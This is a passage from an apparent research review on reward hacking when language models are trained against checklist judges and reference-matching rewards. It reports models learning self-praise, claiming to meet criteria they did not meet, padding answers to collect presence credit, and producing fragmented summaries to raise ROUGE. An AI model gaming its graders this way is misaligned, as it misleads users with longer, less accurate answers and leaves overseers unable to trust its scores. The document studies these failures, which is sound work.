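| VerInstruct | three-part format | 0.86 | step 301 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 |
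| VerInstruct | self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 |

The odds ratio measures whether a feature tends to accompany good answers early in training. Wang and colleagues calculated it from the first 60 steps and counted an answer as good if its checklist score was above 0.5. If $g$ is the share of good answers that have the feature and $q$ the share of poor answers that have it, then

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{g}{1-g} \div \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

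Suppose 20% of good answers and 30% of poor ones contain self-praise. The odds of self-praise are $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$ for good answers and $0.3/0.7 \approx 0.43$ for poor ones, so the odds ratio is about 0.58. A ratio of 1 would mean self-praise is equally common in both.

A low odds ratio delays exploitation because an answer that praises itself gets the bonus but tends to have a lower checklist score, which reduces its lead over the other answers in its group. When a feature is equally common in good and poor answers, the checklist score doesn't offset the bonus. When it is more common in good answers, training on the checklist alone would already make it more frequent.

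Within each set of tasks, exploitation always started later when the odds ratio was lower. But the evidence is thin, with six runs, and the measure is noisy. When Wang and colleagues repeated the HealthBench run on particular words with bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, the odds ratio was 0.79, 0.91 and 0.87. That spread is wider than the gap between some of the features in the table. Exploitation did start earlier with larger bonuses, at steps 133, 91 and 70.

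An odds ratio also doesn't measure how common a feature is. A phrase that appears in one answer in 10,000 can have an odds ratio of 1, but GRPO can't reward it until the model happens to write it. Wang and colleagues suggest that two biases went unexploited for this reason. Friendly blessings were rare in answers to the VerInstruct tasks, and the rigid three-part format was rare in medical answers. They think longer training might have uncovered both.

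Once a model had found a feature, the feature usually spread fast, but the three-part format on VerInstruct spread slowly. To find out why, Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model to produce each feature 300 times. It produced the particular words every time, the tone 98.7% of the time and self-praise 95% of the time, but the format only 66% of the time. The model seems to have been slow to exploit the format because it first had to learn to write it.

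Results with different bonuses support this explanation. The share of answers with the format took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. The share of HealthBench answers with the particular words grew from 20% to 60% in 18 to 29 steps. A model that is better at following format instructions would presumably lack this accidental protection.

### The cost of a rewarded style

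The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training on the checklist score alone. Adding a bonus for particular words (44.4) or for tone (43.2) removed most of that gain. With a bonus for self-praise, the model scored 36.1, well below its score before training.

The model adopted self-praise later than the other HealthBench features, and self-praise did the most damage. Its low odds ratio may explain both. A feature associated with poor answers takes longer to increase reward, but a model that adopts it may also adopt other features of poor answers. Late exploitation can therefore still be severe, and a developer who checks quality only in the first few hundred steps could miss it.

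The models trained on VerInstruct also became less capable. On IFBench, a separate test of instruction following, the model trained without a bonus scored 33.3 and the one trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7. On Arena-Hard, however, the self-praise model scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5, so a developer who relied on that test would have chosen the wrong model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the test's pairwise judge shares some of the planted preferences.

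All of this happened with a checklist in place, but Wang and colleagues added the bonus outside it. The warfarin answer scored 0.70 on its checklist, and the bonus for its self-praising last sentence would have raised that to 1.20. If style had acted only through the judge's verdicts, it could have added at most 0.30.

The experiment therefore shows what happens once a style preference enters the reward, but it doesn't measure how much of that preference a checklist keeps out. To measure that, researchers could add the same preference for self-praise to a judge's instructions, then train one model on the judge's separate verdicts on each criterion and another on its overall ratings. If the bound holds, self-praise should spread more slowly in the first model, or stop spreading once the answers meet most of their criteria.

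### Self-praise without a planted bonus

A model can learn to raise its checklist scores through style without any help from an experimenter. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained on checklist scores increasingly wrote that its answers satisfied the criteria, even when the derivation or explanation the user had asked for was missing. The judge could still give these answers high scores. In the warfarin example, self-praise gets no credit because no criterion mentions it, but this assumes that the judge looks for evidence. A judge that accepts "all the steps are shown above" as evidence can mark a criterion about showing the steps as met.

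To estimate how much the claims raised scores, the study searched for typical phrases and had Qwen3-32B regrade the answers that contained them. The new instructions told the judge not to reward a claim on its own, and to quote the text that supported each criterion's score. Quotations make it easier to catch scores based only on a claim, because an answer that merely claims to contain a derivation has none to quote.

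By step 600, the original judge was giving full marks to all eight answers for 41.2% of the questions. Some of those answers may have deserved full marks, but with the checklist scores tied, only other parts of the reward, such as a length penalty, could make one answer score higher than another. With a method like GRPO, even a very small length penalty could then determine what the model learns from those questions.

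## How training exploits checklists

Giving an answer credit merely for claiming to meet a criterion is one example of false credit. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much false credit results from training and identified the forms it takes. They also found that a model can improve on a correctly applied checklist while its answers get worse in ways the checklist doesn't cover, a problem that a better judge doesn't solve.

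### Two training judges and a panel

In four main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on either medical or science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). The checklists came from RubricHub, a public dataset that language models helped write. A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded the answers with the same checklists and instructions, but its grades did not affect training.

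Several candidate training judges graded the untrained model's answers to 1,000 questions in each subject, and their verdicts were compared with the panel's majority verdicts to choose among them.

| Judge | Medicine: false credits | Medicine: wrong rejections | Science: false credits | Science: wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
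| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

These percentages are shares of all verdicts, which makes the problem look smaller than it is. Before training, the panel accepted only about a quarter of the medical criteria. Out of 100 criteria, then, about 25 are met. GPT-4o-mini wrongly rejects 7 of those and credits the other 18, but it also credits 10 that are unmet. So 10 of its 28 credits, or about 36%, are false. The same calculation gives about 18% for GPT-OSS-120B. (Both figures are rough, because the quarter is a weighted share from a different sample of questions.)

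### The exploitation rate

To follow false credit during training, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the training judge had started to mark as met since an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{new credits that all three panel members reject}}{\text{all new credits}}$$

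Suppose the training judge newly credits 200 criteria. If all three panel members reject 78 of them and only two members reject another 20, the rate is 78/200, or 39%, because only unanimous rejections count.

| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | weak | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | strong | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | weak | rose from 63% to 75% |
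| Science | strong | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By a rough calculation, the weak judge's ordinary errors would produce a rate of 36% in the medical run. The run started close to that, so optimization probably caused the later rise. In science, the same calculation gives 44%, well below the 63% at the start. Either the model began exploiting the judge's weaknesses sooner there, or the calculation is too crude.

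Larger models had the same problem. With the weak judge on medical questions, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. They met more criteria by the panel's standard, but a similar share of their new credits was false.

The rate could also rise without the model learning any tricks. A judge sometimes changes its verdict by chance, and as real improvements run out, credits given by chance make up a larger share of the new credits. But chance alone wouldn't keep raising the training judge's score, which was highest at the end of the medical run with the weak judge. The panel's score rose from 24.6% to 37.9% by the middle of training, then fell to 36.0% by step 450. That drop is small, but *Rubric Dropout* found the same divergence with other models and judges, and nearly all of its training judge's errors were false credits.

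HealthBench scores followed a similar path. With the weak judge, they rose from 21.4% to 29.3% and then fell to 27.7%. With the strong judge, they reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. Exploitation wasted much of the later training, but even the model trained with the weak judge ended with a higher score than it had before training.

The panel isn't a perfect standard either. When medical and science experts graded about 3,200 criteria in each subject, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with them about as well as the panel members did. In medicine, its macro-F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally, was 80.2, compared with 79.7 to 80.9 for the panel members and 76.3 for GPT-4o-mini. Some of the 15% to 21% recorded for the strong judge may therefore be disagreement between equally good judges. The rise with the weak judge is harder to explain that way, because the panel was the same throughout.

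### Three types of false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits by type of mistake. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion, the training judge's explanation and the panel's objections, then described the mistake in one sentence without mentioning the subject matter. A smaller model put each sentence into a category. The examples in the table are invented and use the warfarin checklist.

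| Type | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Gives at least two warning signs of bleeding | "See a doctor if you notice black stools." |
| Implied content | 34.6% | Explains that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | "Ibuprofen is not recommended for people on blood thinners." |
| Loose topical match | 29.4% | Names paracetamol as the usual alternative | "You could try another form of pain relief, such as ibuprofen gel." |

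In the first example, the judge accepts one warning sign where the criterion requires two, although the grading instructions rule out partial credit. In the second, the judge fills in an explanation that a knowledgeable reader could infer but the person asking may not know. In the third, it accepts a related idea in place of the correct one.

The exact shares mean little because the categories overlap. For example, an answer that gives a recommendation without the required reason could fit either of the first two. It matters more that the same few mistakes account for so many cases, because a model can learn to exploit these systematic errors on questions it has never seen, by mentioning many relevant things without being specific about any of them.

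### A warning signal from the model itself

Running a panel of frontier models throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no other judge. At each checkpoint, the model in training writes an answer with the checklist in its prompt. A program then calculates how probable that answer is under the same model, once with the checklist in the prompt and once with only the user's question. If $\ell$ is the logarithm of the probability, the gap is

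$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{question only}} - \ell_{\text{question and checklist}}.$$

The log-probability of a response without the checklist, minus its log-probability with the checklist, is normally negative. It rises towards zero as the model learns to write without the checklist what it would write with it. If a word has a probability of 0.5 with the checklist and 0.2 without it, that word contributes $\ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 \approx -0.92$. If training raises the probability without the checklist to 0.4, the contribution rises to about −0.22. A trick that only fools the judge should do little to close the gap, because the model is unlikely to use it when simply following the checklist.

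With the weak judge, the gap was closest to zero at the checkpoint with the panel's best score for the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models, and 75 steps earlier for the 32-billion-parameter model. Stopping there would have left the panel's score at most 0.13 points below its best, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points below if training had stopped when the training judge's score peaked. The signal is accurate, but in these runs its main benefit would have been to save computing time, with a smaller benefit to quality.

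Longer answers don't explain why the gap closes. Answers grew most with the weak judge, reaching 4.1 times their original length in medicine, compared with 2.8 times with the strong judge. Yet the gap stopped closing in the weak judge's runs and kept closing in the strong judge's.

The calculation also depends on the model writing good answers when it has the checklist, and it did. By the panel's standard, the untrained model met about 75% of the medical criteria with the checklist in its prompt and 25% without it. Part of this difference must come from facts contained in the checklist. For example, one criterion requires the answer to state "that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass" in pregnancy.

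A more serious limit is that the gap depends on the checklist. In the strong judge's runs, the gap and the panel's checklist score both peaked near the end of training. A developer watching both measures would have seen no reason to stop, even though the same panel judged the resulting answers unfavorably when it didn't use the checklist.

### The same judges reach opposite verdicts

For the medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three judge models compare the trained and original models on 500 questions. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it used the checklists, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them. Judges too weak to apply the checklists can't explain this reversal, since the same panel applied them and favored the trained model.

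Without the checklist, each judge rated both answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then overall, and saw each pair in both orders.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
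| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

All three judges lowered their overall ratings, by between 0.74 and 1.39 points.

The checklist verdict on a question was almost unrelated to the verdict of judges who didn't use the checklist. Both methods produced a majority winner on 432 questions. Of these, the checklist-free judges preferred the original model on 82% of the questions where the trained model won on the checklist, and on 86% of those where it lost. Training therefore seems to have changed the model's answers everywhere in a way these judges disliked, whether or not the change earned checklist credit.

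The conflict was much milder on HealthBench. The same trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, and the two methods agreed on 58.5% of the questions with a clear winner, compared with 27.8% on RubricHub. Mahmoud and colleagues say that smaller effects are consistent with HealthBench's checklists, which give more weight to avoiding mistakes. But those checklists can't explain the smaller drop in the checklist-free ratings, because the model never trained on them and the judges didn't see them. A likelier reason is that the answers grew less on HealthBench, to 1.7 times their original length, compared with 2.8 times on RubricHub.

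A more accurate training judge reduced the damage. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. These figures differ slightly from the table's because they come from a separate comparison. In science, the falls were 1.65 and 0.31. A better judge therefore helped even with qualities that the checklist covered badly. In science, though, the original model still won most comparisons, and the trained model won only 37.6%.

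### Criteria that reward adding something

Checklist criteria can give credit for including something (presence criteria) or for avoiding something (absence criteria). Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 RubricHub criteria. Presence criteria accounted for 90.2% of the total weight and absence criteria for 8.6%. The table shows how often the medical model met criteria of each type before and after training with the strong judge.

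| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| A style or manner of explaining | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| No incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
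| Avoidance of a named fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

Overall, the share of presence criteria the model met rose by 14.9 points, and the share of absence criteria it met fell by 2.0 points. Scores on safety disclaimers improved most, probably because a standard sentence advising the reader to see a doctor satisfies many of those criteria. Specific statements carry about half the weight, but scores on them improved much less, since each requires a particular fact.

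Criteria that forbid incorrect statements don't fit this pattern. The model met slightly more of them after training, even though judges without a checklist rated its correctness 0.85 lower than before. These criteria carry so little weight that the increase may be noise, but it is a reason not to treat the ratings alone as proof that correctness fell.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, repeated the experiment with the same starting model, medical checklists from the same source and a different training judge. After training, the share of presence criteria the model met rose by 15.0 points and the share of absence criteria it met fell by 3.2 points, almost the same result as in the earlier experiment. Its answers grew from an average of 2,432 characters to 9,195, and it won only 3.1% of comparisons with the starting model when they were judged without a checklist. In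 science, where answers grew less, it won 38.6%.

In response to a medical question about whether allergies can cause coughing, the trained model explained the causes, listed the usual medicines, wished the user well and signed off as "Qwen". It then added a list of emergency symptoms and signed off again. After that, it repeated the causes and medicines as "detailed information", said goodbye a third time, and listed the same antihistamines in another section. On a science question, the model correctly calculated the work done by a force as $2\pi$, then added a "verification" that wrongly called the force conservative, which would make the work zero. It pointed out the contradiction and kept the right answer, but left the false claim in the text.

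### Does the checklist cause the decline?

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* describes the medical result as verbosity exploitation, meaning that the model writes longer answers with more claims to satisfy presence criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues more cautiously call this a plausible mechanism and say their evidence for it is correlational.

The correlations were calculated from several checkpoints' answers to each question, with every value compared with that question's average. This prevents difficult questions, where a model meets fewer criteria and makes more mistakes, from distorting the result. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer ($r = 0.525$) and to contain more factual claims ($r = 0.439$) and more incorrect claims ($r = 0.204$). Meeting absence criteria was almost unrelated to length.

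The adjustment accounts for difficulty but not for how far training had progressed. Length, claims and presence criteria all increased during training, so they would be correlated even if none of them caused the others. The absence criteria barely changed, which could by itself explain why they were unrelated to length.

Editing answers directly is a better test of the incentive. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, researchers took an untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions, edited one thing at a time and recorded how much each edit changed the checklist score, out of 100.

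| Edit to the answer | Change in checklist score |
|---|---|
| Add relevant material that no criterion asked for | +22.7 |
| Name an item from the checklist without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

Adding material raised scores substantially, while deleting the key advice or recommending a dangerous test hardly changed them. Because only the edit varied, this is causal evidence that such checklists reward additions. It doesn't show that every trained model will learn to add material, but training that raises expected reward would tend to push models that way.

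Checklists seem to reward coverage, which makes answers longer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six judges gave two groups of answers almost identical average scores, 0.875 and 0.868, although one group was 2.3 times as long. Within a single question, longer answers scored higher because they covered more criteria. Those answers were all short and nobody had optimized them, so a trained model might still learn to raise its score through length alone.

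When Ryu and colleagues gave absence criteria more weight, the trained model's share of wins rose only from 3.1% to 8.5%. This suggests that the large weight on presence criteria may not be the main cause of the decline. Adding two general criteria, one for necessary content and one for factual correctness, raised the share from 3.1% to 4.3%. Reweighting may have helped so little because GRPO learns from differences between the 16 answers to a question. If all 16 are padded, they all fail the criterion against padding, so GRPO can't learn from that criterion, whatever its weight.

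*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the practice of adding up separate verdicts, because meeting easy criteria can then make up for failing an important one. Replacing the sum with one overall score, while keeping the same criteria, undid part of the damage. This explanation is compatible with an incomplete checklist, since a sum rewards additions that meet more of the listed criteria, and the checklist does not penalize side effects that it has no criteria for.

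Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and reinforcement learning results can vary with the random seed. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used three seeds for medical training, with a different model and training judge. On average, the score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on a separate set of physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The second score fell by more than 25 points with every seed.

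### How far to trust the checklist-free judges

A judge without a checklist still has style preferences, so its verdict doesn't reflect quality alone. Mahmoud and colleagues also encouraged their judges to favor concise, accurate answers. Their prompt included separate ratings for conciseness and relevance, both of which penalize padding, and they told judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These standards are reasonable for medical advice, but a user who wanted a thorough overview might use others.

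The choice of prompt can change the results greatly. One model that Ryu and colleagues trained with a modified reward won 14.3% of comparisons under this prompt and 65.2% under another. They didn't report the second prompt's results for ordinary checklist training, where the losses were more extreme, so it's unclear whether those losses would persist under that prompt.

Judges also differ in how often they prefer the model from before checklist training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna compared models before and after this training. The table shows each judge's rate, excluding ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

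| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges rated medical answers worse after training and creative writing much better. In science, their ratings almost completely disagreed. When asked separately about unnecessary material, DeepSeek-V4-Pro also found more of it in the trained model's science answers, but it gave more weight to their completeness. The finding that checklist training makes answers worse is therefore well supported in medicine and wrong for creative writing, while in science it depends on how one weighs completeness against unnecessary material.

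Whether the gains in medicine outweigh the extra length depends partly on how heavily the score penalizes length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) adjusts HealthBench scores by subtracting $c(L - 2000)$, where $L$ is the answer's length in characters. The constant $c$ is $2.94 \times 10^{-5}$ for HealthBench Professional and $7.84 \times 10^{-5}$ for HealthBench Hard. The strong-judge model of Mahmoud and colleagues improved from 21.2 to 30.8 on ordinary HealthBench as its answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. After adjustment, its score rises from 21.0 to 26.6 with the smaller constant but falls slightly, from 20.7 to 19.5, with the larger one. Neither constant was meant for ordinary HealthBench, so these adjusted scores are only illustrative.

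The increase in incorrect claims is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste, because a false medical statement is a fault in an answer of any length. However, meeting more presence criteria was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were wrong ($r = -0.008$). If an answer grows from 10 claims to 30 and one in ten is wrong in both versions, the number of errors rises from one to three. The panel rated correctness by the number of errors, so its rating would fall from about 5 to 3 even though the share of wrong claims is the same.

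The correlations therefore support the conclusion that the trained model makes more false statements per answer, but not that a larger share of its statements are false. The distinction may not matter much to a patient, who could act on any of the three mistakes in the longer answer and usually can't tell which statements are wrong.

A long answer can also hide the advice that matters. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters. The answer failed one of the physicians' criteria for this case, that the referral to a doctor should not be buried in verbose text.

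## Training toward a reference answer

A developer can also train a model toward a reference answer without turning it into a checklist. In Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiment, training with a judge that had only a reference answer produced about two-thirds of the gain from the best checklist. But a reference answer has a particular wording, length and format as well as facts, and rewarding a model for matching it may reinforce any of these.

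### Three ways to reward a match

A program can measure how similar an answer is to the reference. A judge can decide whether the answer and the reference are equivalent, or use the reference to choose the better of two answers. Suppose the reference for the warfarin question is "Paracetamol is usually the safer choice for people who take warfarin." One answer is a correct paraphrase: "If you are on warfarin, try paracetamol before other painkillers." The other is fluent but wrong: "Aspirin is usually the safer choice for people who take warfarin."

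| Reward | Correct paraphrase | Wrong answer in the reference's words |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (shared words) | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| BLEU (shared runs of words) | 0 | 0.89 |
| Judge's verdict of equivalence | accepted | rejected |
| Judge's preference, guided by the reference | wins | loses |

The last two rows assume that the judge works as intended. The first two are simple arithmetic. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, uses the share $p_n$ of the answer's runs of $n$ words that also occur in the reference:

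$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \min\left(1,\ e^{1 - r/c}\right),$$

where $c$ is the length of the answer and $r$ the length of the reference. BP penalizes answers shorter than the reference. The wrong answer matches 10 of 11 words, 9 of 10 pairs, 8 of 9 triples and 7 of 8 runs of four, so it scores $(7/11)^{1/4} \approx 0.89$. The paraphrase shares only "warfarin" and "paracetamol" with the reference and has no matching pair, so it scores 0, or slightly more with the smoothing that most software applies.

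BERTScore, which *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) describes alongside ROUGE, compares words by their meaning in context, so it would score the paraphrase higher. It would probably also penalize the incorrect "aspirin" only slightly, because the two drugs' names appear in similar contexts.

Judging whether a response is equivalent to the reference avoids this problem when the answer is short and definite. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 2,000 answers to reasoning questions, half of them correct. The best judge was right 95.9% of the time, and 87.9% of the time on a harder set of answers that had divided other judges. The test left out proofs and open-ended questions, where "equivalent to the reference" has no clear meaning. Even when given the correct answer, judges have accepted near-empty responses, with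 false-positive rates as high as 80%. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, retrained judges on examples of such responses, and those judges almost never accepted them.

A guided preference still works when neither answer is equivalent to the reference, so it is the natural choice for open-ended tasks. It also leaves the judge to decide which kinds of similarity to the reference matter.

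### Summaries that matched in fragments

Researchers trained models on similarity scores long before they used language models as judges. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a small network to summarize news articles, using human-written summaries as references. The reward was ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. People then rated 100 summaries from each version of the network on a scale from 1 to 10.

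| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the references word by word | 38.3 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.2 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Paulus and colleagues found that the network with the highest ROUGE score wrote the worst summaries. One, about a Formula 1 race, started well and then broke down into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." That summary scored 50.0, while the readable one from the imitation-trained network scored 41.6. ROUGE doesn't check grammar, so a fragment can raise the score if it contains a matching word. When they rewarded matching pairs of words instead, summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

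*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) similarly found that training on ROUGE-L raised ROUGE but lowered scores on measures based on question answering. The summaries also tended to drift into meaningless text as they went on.

Paulus and colleagues fixed the problem by combining the reward with imitation, probably because imitation kept the output close to ordinary language. The drift penalty in GRPO has a similar effect. Modern language models also start out far more fluent than the 2017 network, so its broken fragments are a poor guide to how they would exploit a similarity score.

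### BLEU as a reward for modern models

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) first checked whether BLEU agrees with people. They took about 900 pairs of chatbot answers that users had compared and had other models write references. With five references, BLEU scored the user's preferred answer higher in 74.2% of pairs, compared with 76.7% and 77.6% for two reward models and 65.1% for always picking the longer answer. This was surprising given the older view, repeated in *Semantically-Aware Rewards*, that measures like BLEU correlate poorly with human preferences on long answers. BLEU did poorly in mathematics, where equivalent expressions can look different.

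From a set of 50,000 instructions, they then selected the 5,000 on which the model's own answers had the lowest BLEU scores, and trained three models on these with GRPO. GPT-4.1-mini judged the results on four tests of instruction following. The table gives the averages.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitating the references, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
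| Imitating the references, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

Training with BLEU as the reward worked nearly as well as training with the reward model, and slightly better on Llama. But training the models to imitate the same references for as many steps worked better than BLEU on both Qwen models and equally well on Llama. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having good references, and BLEU is one of several ways to use them.

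Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) later reported less favourable results for the BLEU reward in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 instructions and averaged its scores on five tests. The average was 31.6 with the BLEU reward, 36.3 with imitation and 37.3 with a reward model. They chose the instructions at random, which may explain part of the gap. When Chang and colleagues compared training on 1,000 random instructions with training on the 1,000 hardest, the scores were 40.7 and 45.3.

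Jiang and colleagues propose a reward that openly includes surface features. Half of it measures whether keywords from the reference appear in the same order, and the other half comes from small programs that check properties such as length and markdown. In the example above, if the keywords are "paracetamol" and "warfarin", the paraphrase contains both in reverse order and the wrong answer contains only "warfarin". Each gets half of the keyword credit, so the reward doesn't distinguish them on content.

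Even so, training with this reward gave the best average in the comparison, 39.8, and the highest IFEval score, 47.8, against 43.2 for the reward model and 39.5 for BLEU. Programs grade IFEval, so that gain can't come from a judge's preferences. Long references contain many keywords, and an answer that has most of them in order is usually about the right things. A reward that is easy to fool on a single sentence can therefore still be useful on average, at least until a model learns to fool it.

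### A model that judges itself with references

The training experiment in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* used a judge's preference instead of a formula. Shi and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 write references for 60,000 instructions, which cost about $40. They first fine-tuned two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B with only basic instruction training, to imitate these references.

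Each fine-tuned model then wrote five answers to every instruction and compared all ten pairs itself, using the RefEval prompt and the reference. That came to 600,000 judgements per model. For each instruction, the answers with the best and worst records became a training pair for DPO. For comparison, Shi and colleagues repeated this step with the same models judging without references, with two similarity scores, and with ArmoRM, a reward model.

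| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Imitating the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| then DPO with ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| then DPO with BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| then DPO with itself as judge, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| then DPO with itself as judge, with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
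| then DPO with ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Averaged over the two models, showing the judge a reference added 5.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.6 on Arena-Hard. The gain is consistent but smaller than the gains from the other training steps. For Llama on AlpacaEval, imitation added 28.9 points, judging without a reference added 13.6, and the reference added another 5.6. Each Arena-Hard score has a margin of error of about plus or minus two points, so Qwen's gain of 2.3 there could be due to chance.

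The guided judge beat both similarity scores in every comparison, by between 5.7 and 19.1 points. Shi and colleagues did not test BLEU. Training with the similarity scores still improved every result over imitation alone, so rewarding resemblance did no visible harm here. The method left little room for harm, because the model had already learned to write like DeepSeek-V3 and wrote its five answers before DPO began, so the reward could only choose among answers with much the same style.

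The reference helped most on coding and mathematics, as expected if references work best when there is one right answer. It helped Qwen less on creative tasks but still helped Llama considerably. Shi and colleagues suggest that a model needs more thorough prior training, which Llama had, to use a reference well on open-ended tasks.

With weaker references, from GPT-4o-mini, the guided judge improved Llama by only 1.8 points on AlpacaEval but by 16.6 on Arena-Hard. One possible explanation is that GPT-4o, which scored Arena-Hard, gives higher scores to the style of a smaller model from its own family. This is only a guess, because an older OpenAI model scored AlpacaEval, where the gain was small.

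Language-model judges scored both tests, so the gains are limited evidence of better substance. The AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length, but not for format or tone. DeepSeek-V3 scores 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard, so a model that becomes more like it will tend to score higher, whether it has learned DeepSeek's knowledge or its style. We can't separate these two explanations because Shi and colleagues don't report how long the trained models' answers were or how much those answers overlapped with the references.

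They also didn't train with RefMatch. Training one model with RefMatch and another with RefEval would show whether asking for similarity outright leads to more copying.

### Observed and feared copying

The clearest cases of exploitation come from formulas that compute rewards by matching words. Besides the broken summaries, a recent example is in emotion recognition. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model described a person's emotions and earned reward when its words matched those in the reference. The formula ignored synonyms, so extra words carried no penalty and each new one was another chance of a match. The model learned to produce long lists of emotion words. To counter this, the researchers multiplied the reward by a penalty that grew with the number of words.

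BLEU discourages padding because every unmatched word lowers the share that matches. Chang and colleagues found no sign that their models padded answers to raise BLEU. Qwen2.5-7B's answers averaged 686 tokens after BLEU training, 554 after training with the reward model and 947 after one pass of imitation. It used markdown in 71% of answers after BLEU training, 91% after training with the reward model and 48% after imitation.

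After BLEU training, Qwen2.5-3B began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", a habit it didn't copy from the references, since under 1% of them contain the phrase. When trained with the reward model instead, it began 70.6% of its answers with "Sure!". Chang and colleagues think that GRPO amplified a tendency Qwen already had. One extra word barely changes the BLEU score of a long answer, so the BLEU reward did little to discourage the habit.

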